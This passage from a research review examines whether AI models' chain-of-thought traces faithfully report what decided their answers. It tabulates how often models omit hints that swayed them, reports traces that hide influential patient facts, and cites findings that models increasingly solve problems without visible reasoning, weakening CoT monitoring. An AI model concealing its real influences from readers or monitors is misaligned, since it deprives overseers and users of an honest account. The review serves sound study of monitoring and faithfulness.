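| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
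| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

The rates depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B has the seventh-highest rate by one measure and the highest by the other. DeepSeek R1's 74.8% is almost twice the earlier 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure.

The kind of hint matters too, but the two measures disagree about which kinds models leave out:

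| Hint | Cases | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Wording and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

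The abstract lists the professor's opinion among the hints that models disclosed least, but by the second measure, models disclosed it most. This is probably because in many traces the model mentioned the professor, then argued for the answer as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. A reader of such a trace would at least know that the hint was there.

Closed models have also failed to mention hints that changed their answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), misleading hints on medical questions lowered the accuracy of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

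### Reasons to doubt the rates

Some of the switches may have happened by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint at the right answer, researchers using the test would have attributed all 16 switches to the hint and counted the model as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

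Young's experiment is less exposed to this problem because the hints pointed to one particular wrong answer and the settings kept random variation low. But the problem could still affect the results for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed few answers. Moving the wrong option to the top of the list, without any written hint, led models to switch to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If about as many switches happened by chance with the earlier-conversation hint, they would make up 29% of the 650 switches counted for that hint. The disclosure rate among the rest would then be about 50% rather than 35.5%, assuming none of the chance switches came with a disclosure.

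Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint doesn't by itself make the reasoning unfaithful, because it is wrong to assume that a model's computation fits neatly into a step-by-step account. On this view, any readable trace has to omit something. That is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, but when the trace omits the hint, a user who wants to know why the model changed its answer still misses the most important fact.

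A trace that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful in other places. The test checks only one influence, which the researchers already know about, and an ordinary question may contain several that nobody has thought to look for.

Even so, reasoning that doesn't mention a cue can be evidence that the cue didn't decide the answer. Suppose a cue sways 10% of a model's answers, and the model mentions the cue only in those cases. If it mentions the cue in 70% of them, the chance that the cue decided an answer falls from 10% to about 3% when the reasoning doesn't mention it. If it mentions the cue in only 25% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%.

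### Traces that help without describing the work

A second line of research tests whether a trace helps the model only if it means what it appears to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. They solved each maze with a standard search algorithm and recorded the algorithm's steps in a fixed format. Each step has an exact meaning, so a program could check every trace the models produced, which is practically impossible with pages of ordinary English.

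The researchers trained one model on maze solutions alone and another on the solutions plus the search steps for each maze. For a third model, they shuffled the search steps, so each maze had its own solution but the steps from a different maze.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | no traces |
| Solutions and matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
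| Solutions and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The irrelevant traces helped as much as the matching ones. They helped more on a second type of maze, which had loops and open areas. The model trained on irrelevant traces solved 89.1% of these mazes, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on matching traces. Someone reading the output of the model trained on irrelevant traces would see an orderly search followed by a correct path, but the search would not be valid for that maze.

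The researchers also write that models trained on matching traces often reached correct solutions through invalid traces. This was rare on mazes like those in the table, where only 2.3% of correct solutions had an invalid trace, but common on harder mazes of the same type. In a version with less training data, about half of the correct solutions to the hardest mazes had invalid traces.

Trace length was also an unreliable sign of difficulty. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer traces for problems that needed more search steps (rank correlation of 0.98), but on an unfamiliar type of maze the correlation was 0.02.

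These models had about 380 million parameters and learned an artificial notation, so the experiment shows what is possible, but DeepSeek R1's reasoning in English may work differently. The experiment also measures whether a trace is a correct search, which isn't quite the same as whether it is faithful. A model could make a mistake in its search, report the mistake accurately and still find a path.

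Bhambri and colleagues compared how useful reasoning traces are to models with how clear they are to people. They trained four small language models to answer questions about the timing of events, using R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. Readers rated the same four kinds of text and found the raw traces tiring.

Raw traces were the best training material for three of the four models, and the algorithm's reasoning was among the worst. But when people rated how well they understood the model's reasoning, raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for summaries and 4.56 for the algorithm's reasoning. The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages.

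The study's "faithfulness" rating measures whether readers thought the reasoning was complete and consistent with the passage. Readers can't tell from those qualities what led the model to its answer. The results suggest that text can be useful to a model without being clear to people, and vice versa.

### Steps the model has to write down

The case for trusting traces is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without them. METR argues that a trace is best understood as a scratchpad. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect the trace to mention it. If using the hint requires several calculations, the model needs somewhere to do them, and they will probably appear in the trace.

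To test this, METR gave three models maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a sum or a brainteaser. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR asked the models to work out each clue without writing any steps, and classed a clue as needing a reasoning trace if the models succeeded at most 1% of the time.

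In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three where the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This is a much better result than the disclosure rates above, but METR used a looser standard. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then add 7 and answer 23. Under the looser standard, METR counts this trace as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the sum came from. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

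The relaxed standard may be enough for many purposes. An automated detector given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. However, the detector was designed to look for a particular kind of influence, and chatbot users often don't know what kind to look for. METR had also pushed the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and this may have made mentions of the clues more common.

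METR doesn't expect simple influences to show up reliably in a model's displayed reasoning, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV or telling users what they want to hear. These are among the influences that people relying on a model's advice would most want to know about.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that such influences can stay hidden even when the model needs its trace to reach the answer. They gave models patient records and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. Instead of planting a cue, they removed one fact from a record and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. If it is correct in a share $p_1$ of attempts with the fact and $p_0$ without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct diagnoses:

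$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 40%, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct ones. Faithful reasoning traces should then use the patient's sex at least a fifth of the time.

The researchers looked at cases where, without a trace, the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, $R$ averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". The reasoning in the traces almost never used either fact. Further tests suggested that most of the influence passed through the reasoning rather than being added at the end, so the traces were not just justifying a diagnosis the model had already reached.

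The two percentages are averages over only the cases where removing the fact lowered the success rate by more than eight points, although the abstract reads as if they covered all correct diagnoses that needed a trace. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

These results are compatible with METR's. A model needs several steps to work out a brainteaser, so those steps appear in the trace, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence a diagnosis at many points without needing a step of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become informative about a factor when the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, but they haven't tested this.

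The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about six minutes. METR's argument still applies to tasks too long for a model to solve without written steps, but that limit is rising.

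### The extra step in a summary

Most users of the largest companies' products see at most a summary of the model's reasoning trace. The trace may omit something that influenced the answer, and the summary may omit more. If a trace mentions a cue in 70% of the cases where the cue influenced the answer, and the summary keeps half of those mentions, readers will learn of the cue in 35% of those cases. When the summary doesn't mention the cue, readers can't tell whether the trace also omitted it.

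A summary can't correct the first kind of omission unless its writer has another source of information, and Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries than to write the answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls AI companies offer, lists OpenAI's failure to provide raw traces as a limit on what OpenAI's customers can monitor.

Information in a reasoning trace can be missing from the text that follows it. In Young's experiment, where that text was the model's answer and not a summary of the trace, a rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but some answers may have been too short to mention the hint because the prompt asked models to select one option.

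Summaries can also make an account look more orderly than it was. In the hiring experiment, the brief version left out the AI's expressions of doubt. Readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study felt they understood R1's reasoning better from a summary, but their ratings don't establish whether the summary was closer to what R1 had computed.

### Faithful reasoning and correct reasoning

A reasoning trace can be unfaithful and still prove that the answer is correct. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime, and the prompt includes a note saying it isn't. The model takes its answer from the note, then writes that it tried small primes and found that 17 × 23 = 391. That account of how it got the answer is false, but anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm that 391 isn't prime.

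A faithful trace can also be wrong, as the original rationale about Reno may have been. A user who learned that it was faithful would know where the mistake came from, but the answer would be no better.

Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs reasons they can check, and it may not matter whether the model used those reasons to reach its answer. Faithfulness matters when the question is about the model itself, such as whether it would give a man and a woman with the same test results the same diagnosis. A correct diagnosis with sound medical reasons doesn't show whether it would. A hospital could find out more by changing the patient's sex in the record and running the model again.

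## Do users take the trace for a true account of the decision?

Many users probably do take a reasoning trace for a record of how the model decided, but hardly anyone has asked them directly. Researchers have better evidence on whether people can work out from a trace what influenced the model. In one experiment, participants did little better than chance.

Whether users believe a trace is a complete record is a separate question from whether they read it correctly. Someone who doubts the trace may still correctly pick out the step that settled the answer. If someone believes the trace is complete and also misreads it, a warning could correct the belief but wouldn't teach them to read the trace.

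### What people say about displayed thinking

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from *Watching AI Think*, in which 234 people discussed personal problems with a chatbot. The researchers asked those who saw the chatbot's displayed thinking how they felt about it, and some described it as a view of the real process. One liked "seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". Another said the display confirmed that the chatbot's information came from what it considered reliable sources.

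GPT-4o wrote the displayed thinking in response to a prompt that asked for a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions. For one group, the prompt also asked it to stress reliable knowledge and expert guidance. The advice came from a separate prompt, which was the same for people who saw no thinking, so the display was not a record of how the chatbot arrived at its advice. The thinking stayed on screen for five seconds before the advice appeared, whatever the problem, yet one participant gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding".

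Other participants were less convinced, and one said that the chatbot's attempt at sympathy "felt fake". The comments show that some people read such text as a record, but the paper doesn't count how many held each view. The researchers' question used the word "thinking", which may have encouraged people to describe the display that way. A statement of good intentions also looks very different from a real trace on a maths problem.

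No published survey or interview study seems to have asked users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini what they think the displayed reasoning is. More is known about researchers, many of whom treat it as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updated the 2025 survey of papers on chains of thought. It used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers and found 217 whose main claims would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. That share did not fall between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although evidence of unfaithful reasoning was already available. If specialists assume the reasoning is faithful, ordinary users may well assume so too, but the survey doesn't test that.

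In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) propose why users would believe the trace. Traces contain phrases such as "I initially assume" and "upon reconsidering", which people normally use to report their own thoughts, and products add status labels such as "reflecting" and "planning". Lack and colleagues argue that these cues make the system seem able to reason, and that people then defer to it if they also think it knows more than they do. Seeming able to reason isn't enough by itself, they say, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. The paper is a conceptual argument with no user data, and they describe the evidence that such misconceptions lead to deference as anecdotal.

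### Which displays seemed to explain the model

In their exam experiment, Palod and colleagues came close to asking people whether they believed the trace was a true account of the decision. They asked, "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" People said yes for 56.5% of full traces, 64.0% of trace summaries and 83.0% of one-sided post-hoc explanations. But only the full traces were generated by DeepSeek R1 on the way to its answer, while DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations afterwards.

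Short post-hoc explanations gave people the feeling of understanding how the model reached its answer more often than traces did. The gap of 26.5 points is about six standard errors if the ratings are independent, and would be about two if each person had given the same reply to all eight problems. So the feeling doesn't depend on seeing text that came before the answer.

It is less clear whether people believed the justification was a record of the decision. The question used the term "AI reasoning" for every display, including the explanations V3 had written, so participants had no reason to suspect otherwise. Participants could also say yes because the text showed how to get from the problem to the answer, without having a view on what happened inside the model. Raw traces are long and tiring to read, which could explain their lower rating just as well as doubts about whether they were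 genuine.

The ratings were closely related to acceptance. When people found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, but only 55.8% of those judgements were right. Accepting every one of these answers would have made them right 54.9% of the time. The paper's figures for acceptance, accuracy and false trust are enough to reconstruct acceptance of right and wrong answers separately:

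| Display | Said it helped | Helped: accepted right / wrong answers | Did not help: accepted right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 56.5% | 89% / 84% | 53% / 22% |
| Trace summary | 64.0% | 83% / 71% | 32% / 18% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 83.0% | 79% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 73% / 45% | 52% / 50% |

When people felt that a trace had shown them how the model reached its answer, they accepted nearly every answer. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 4 points in these cases, compared with 30 points when they felt the trace had not helped. The comparison was unplanned, and the difference is about 2.2 standard errors if the judgements are independent.

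Palod and colleagues write that people who find a trace helpful end up believing that the model reasoned correctly and that its answer must be right, but the evidence is a correlation, and accepting the answer could instead make the trace seem helpful. Participants judged the answer first and rated the text's helpfulness afterwards, so someone who had already rejected an answer may have been reluctant to say that the reasoning helped. Easier problems may also have made both the traces clearer and the readers more confident. To test whether people accept an answer because they feel they understand the trace, researchers would have to vary how clear the trace seems while keeping the problem and the answer the same.

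### Picking the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell from a model's trace how the model reached its answer. They collected traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school maths problems, all of which the models solved. To find out whether one sentence in a trace depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off random variation, so only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new versions were in meaning. If the versions were very different, the researchers concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one.

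They then made 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a problem and the trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Deleting only one of the four changed the target, and participants had to pick that one. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun with that sentence deleted. The 80 participants all had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

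| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Individuals, all questions | 29.0% |
| Individuals, DeepSeek R1 traces | 37.8% |
| Individuals, Qwen3-32B traces | 20.9% |
| Most popular choice, all questions | 40% |
| Most popular choice, where at least half of the people agreed | 40% |

On average, participants got about two more questions right out of 50 than they would have by guessing. The best score was 48%. Having a scientific background, using AI frequently, and spending longer on a question made no significant difference. The 68 of 80 participants who had seen reasoning text before did no better than the rest.

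The majority's choices suggest that people weren't simply guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen by chance. They shared an idea of how the trace worked, and it was wrong on 15 of those 25 questions. (The abstract gives the majority's accuracy on high-agreement questions as 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives that figure. The 40% in the body of the paper is 10 out of 25.)

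The average of 29% also combines different results for the two models. People scored above chance on R1's traces and below chance on Qwen's, so Qwen's traces seem to have led them towards the wrong sentence. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, and a few unusual ones could have produced much of the gap. The main test of this difference allows for variation between participants but not between questions. With so few questions, a new set of 50 might well give an average at or below 25%.

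### What the test asks of a reader

The examples help explain the low scores. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another option looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem's numbers, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" remark, the model started a different sentence. It didn't need the restatement because the problem, which gives the distance, was still in its input.

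In another trace, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" This check depended on the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model went straight on to state the total. Readers asked what had prompted the check most often chose the step that calculated the discounted price. Readers who take such checks as a sign of doubt about a particular step could easily be mistaken about the cause.

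These examples also show how demanding the test is. Readers have to identify what made the model write one sentence instead of another at a particular point, which can differ from the facts the answer rests on. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four. Most people understood the arithmetic but wrongly chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The calculation needs that fact, but deleting the statement changed nothing because the trace repeated the fact just before the target.

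Levy and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on the mismatch, since finding one influence is easier than finding them all. That holds for influence as they define it, but deleting a step may change a sentence without changing the solution. For example, the model may start with a different remark and then do the same calculations. Levy and colleagues don't report whether deletions changed the final answer, so their experiment can't show that people misread the steps that determined it. The problems were also easy. In harder problems, the important steps might stand out more, or they might be harder to spot in a longer trace.

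Readers who can't tell which sentence led to which, and so fail this test, can still learn something about what a model will do from what it writes. In the earlier experiment where people predicted a model's answers to altered questions, its explanations made their predictions more accurate.

### Steps that change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. They restarted the model from each point in its reasoning 50 times and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. If $v_t$ is that share when the model restarts just after step $t$, then

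$$\text{importance of step } t = v_t - v_{t-1}.$$

The wording of a reasoning step may reveal little about its effect on the answer. In one geometry solution, the model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and this step had no effect. In the same solution it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching its correct final answer from about 52% to 94%.

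The judges in this study were Qwen language models, not people. They read the solutions and rated the importance of every step. A step counted as important if it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points, and about 2% of steps in the main set of solutions did. To estimate how well a judge could do, the researchers used half of the restarts to predict the results of the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth as high as that prediction on a measure that rewards finding important steps without false alarms.

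Training the judges on measured examples helped, mostly when the solution's final answer was wrong. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. Du and colleagues suggest that part of this difference may arise because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

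These results concern a step's effect on reaching the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The judges did even worse when the researchers measured its effect on reaching the right answer. Most of the solutions came from small models with thinking mode turned off, so they were ordinary step-by-step answers, not long reasoning traces. People might notice things the Qwen judges missed, although Levy and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it.

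A step can be necessary and still have no importance by this measure. If a model would always work out a subtotal, restarting it just before that step makes no difference, because it works out the subtotal again. The same limitation affects Du and colleagues' conclusion that some problems are effectively solved before the response begins. With thinking mode on, 61% of a small model's solutions were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. But the model wrote out the rest of its reasoning after each restart, so although the figures show that the outcome was predictable, the model may still have needed to write the steps.

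### Labels and warnings

A product could warn users that the displayed reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. No published experiment seems to have tested such a warning on a reasoning trace, so the nearest evidence comes from warnings about other problems.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

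The two specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

The title draws a sharper contrast than these results support. The specific warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered perceived objectivity (0.11). The 95% intervals for the effects on that belief include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth detecting. The warnings may therefore have weakened the belief by a small but worthwhile amount that the experiment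 couldn't confirm.

General disclaimers may also do little. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice paragraphs shown under different disclaimer conditions. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and people rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25. The overall average doesn't show how much the disclaimers changed trust, and people may misjudge what influenced them.

A warning about a trace would serve a different purpose from either of these. All of a flattering chatbot's advice is suspect, but an unfaithful trace can still contain a sound argument. Readers should keep checking the trace's steps but stop treating it as a complete list of influences. Lack and colleagues would go further and discourage asking models to give users reasons at all, with a caution in AI literacy training. In the exam experiment, however, people who saw only the answer were the worst at telling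 right answers from wrong ones. A warning that made readers ignore the trace could impair their judgment in the same way.

An experiment could measure both effects by showing all participants the same answers and traces and warning half of them. Comparing how often each group accepted right and wrong answers would show whether the warning made people less discerning. Researchers could measure belief without asking about "thinking" by having people predict what the model would do if one fact changed. For example, if the trace for a diagnosis never mentions the patient's sex, a reader who takes the trace as complete should expect the same diagnosis for a patient of the other sex.

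## Which ways of laying out reasoning help people find errors?

Showing the solution to a short maths problem one step at a time, with aids for following each number, seems to help people find errors in it. Adding a plan or a list of smaller questions probably doesn't help, although many readers like those layouts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were asked to look for errors, whereas most chatbot users are trying to do something else.

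### Six layouts of the same problem

Lim and colleagues showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six layouts. In the simplest, GPT-5 answered without being asked for reasoning. For the plain step-by-step text layout, the researchers told it to think step by step. The plan-then-solve layout lists the known facts and a plan, then carries out the plan. The least-to-most layout splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The template layout applies a general method for that type of problem, and the voting layout draws on several attempts and shows how many agreed.

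One of the researchers' prompts uses a problem about apples. Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. In two of the layouts, the solution could look like this:

| Plain step-by-step text | Plan, then solution |
|---|---|
| 1. Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. | 1. Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more. |
| 2. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. | 2. Plan: work out Anna's apples, then add Elsa's. |
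| | 3. Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. |
| | 4. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. |

The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants named the step they thought was wrong, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

| Layout | Flagged a planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms on correct solutions | Votes for most helpful |
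|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasoning | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Voting | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-then-solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

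People flagged at least 92% of the errors with every layout, so the layouts differed mainly in whether people could say where the error was. The percentages for picking the right step leave out anyone who missed the error or couldn't tell where it was. With those people included, the faulty step was found in 21 of 24 cases with plain text, 12 of 24 with plan-then-solve and 19 of 26 with least-to-most. Plain text's lead over plan-then-solve is about three standard errors, but its lead over least-to-most could easily be chance.

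The false-alarm rates are less certain. Two people raised a false alarm with plain text and five did with plan-then-solve, but these counts include people who said they couldn't tell.

Repetition may explain why people noticed nearly every error in plan-then-solve but identified the correct step for only half of them. Suppose step 1 in the right-hand column said that Anna had 3 more apples, and step 3 added 3. A reader could reasonably pick either step, but only one would count as correct. Lim and colleagues don't report which wrong steps people chose, so this explanation is a guess.

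### How far to trust the comparison

For factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the least-to-most and template layouts, which were easier to edit cleanly. Plain-text solutions to factual problems were therefore always correct. If about a third of the participants were given factual problems, roughly 17 of the 26 correct plain-text solutions were to factual problems. The low false-alarm rate for plain text may reflect the type of problem as much as the layout.

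Each participant also judged the same problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without. This probably made errors easier to notice than they would be in a single solution, because someone who had just read that the total was 12 could spot a different total in the next version without checking the reasoning.

The participants were students who responded to announcements in the principal investigator's courses. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six layouts, which ruled out about four in five candidate problems. The results may not apply to harder problems, where solutions are longer and a plan might be more useful.

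### What people preferred

According to the abstract, participants preferred layouts based on plans and smaller questions, although plain text was better for finding errors. But plan-then-solve won overall by only two votes out of 50, and plain text tied for second.

People's opinions about finding errors were also fairly accurate. When asked which layout made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain text, 9 chose least-to-most and 6 chose plan-then-solve. Least-to-most came first only for locating errors, with 13 votes to plain text's 10, although Lim and colleagues write that participants rated it best for both detecting and locating them. Choosing it for locating errors was reasonable, since people who picked a step in that layout were right nine times out of ten.

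Participants agreed much less about which steps mattered. On a separate problem, they picked the step most important to the answer and a step that introduced an important supporting fact. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Depending on the layout, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the most important step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step.

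For plain text, the two figures were 0.30 and 0.07. People can apparently find a wrong step without agreeing on what the other steps contribute. Checking whether 5 + 2 is 7, for example, doesn't require knowing how much the rest of the solution depends on it. This fits the earlier result that readers could rarely tell which sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

### Graphs, code and buttons

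Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and varied how it was presented. They gave each of 125 students at two American universities ten solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw all ten in one of four formats, including ordinary text.

The other three were interactive. All showed a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. The interactive text version revealed one step each time the reader pressed a button. The code version wrote each step as a line of a simple program, such as "anna = elsa + 2", and tracked each variable's value. The graph version drew quantities as boxes and operations as lines between them. For the apples problem, boxes for Elsa's 5 apples and the 2 extra apples would lead to a box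 for Anna's 7.

| | Ordinary text | Interactive text | Code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Identified the faulty step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

The abstract calls the first row error-detection rates, but the row also counts judgments of the one correct solution. The other nine solutions each contained a different type of planted error. Someone who called all ten wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced set would have needed 18 problems, which they thought would tire people.

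The figures still show that the graph group caught more errors. It caught 84% of them if everyone in the group judged the correct solution correctly, and 95% if everyone misjudged it. The same calculation gives 71% to 82% for ordinary text, so the ranges don't overlap. But each person saw only one correct solution, so the paper gives no usable false-alarm rate, and the graph might also have made people more suspicious of correct solutions.

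The results for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, since a reader can't find it just by being suspicious of everything. People identified it significantly better with all three interactive versions than with ordinary text. The three versions didn't differ significantly in how accurately people judged the solutions, so the colours, summary and buttons may have helped more than the graph.

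The abstract also says the interactive versions were faster, but none of the differences between individual versions was significant. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy, faulty steps and time, so at least some of these are probably copying mistakes. The separate comparisons with ordinary text don't have this problem.

Lim and colleagues' participants did best with plain text, but the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues gave people tools for following the same few steps, while Lim and colleagues used different prompts, which produced different text. Both results are compatible with the idea that readers benefit from short steps they can follow, but not from extra text around those steps.

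### When highlights mislead

Coloured highlighting can also make people accept more mistakes. *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", had language models mark the facts in a question and the places where their answers used them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either with or without the highlights, taking up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, with mistakes the models had made themselves rather than planted ones.

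| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Discrimination | 51.0 points | 39.3 points |
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

Students decided faster with highlights but accepted many more of the wrong answers. If the two groups were the same size, the increase in acceptance is about 2.6 standard errors for wrong answers and less than one for right answers. Highlights raise user accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, by the same break-even calculation as for written explanations. *HoT* makes a similar point about models that are usually right.

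Zhou and colleagues took the idea of consistent colours from this work, but their students found more errors. Those students had no time limit and had to name the faulty step whenever they called a solution wrong. Highlights that a model chooses may also draw attention to the facts it used, when the mistake is in a fact it did not use. Neither experiment tested whether these factors explain the different results.

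### Diagrams of long traces

The solutions in these experiments had only a few steps, but real reasoning traces can have a hundred or more. There is little evidence that diagrams help people find errors, although they might seem more useful for traces that long.

*ReTrace* compared two diagrams of a model's reasoning with the raw trace. Of its 18 participants, 17 preferred one of the diagrams to the raw trace. But 17 people judged the answer correctly with the raw trace, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the other. The problems were easy, so the diagrams had almost no room to improve on the raw trace. The diagrams helped people estimate how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, largely because they displayed that proportion.

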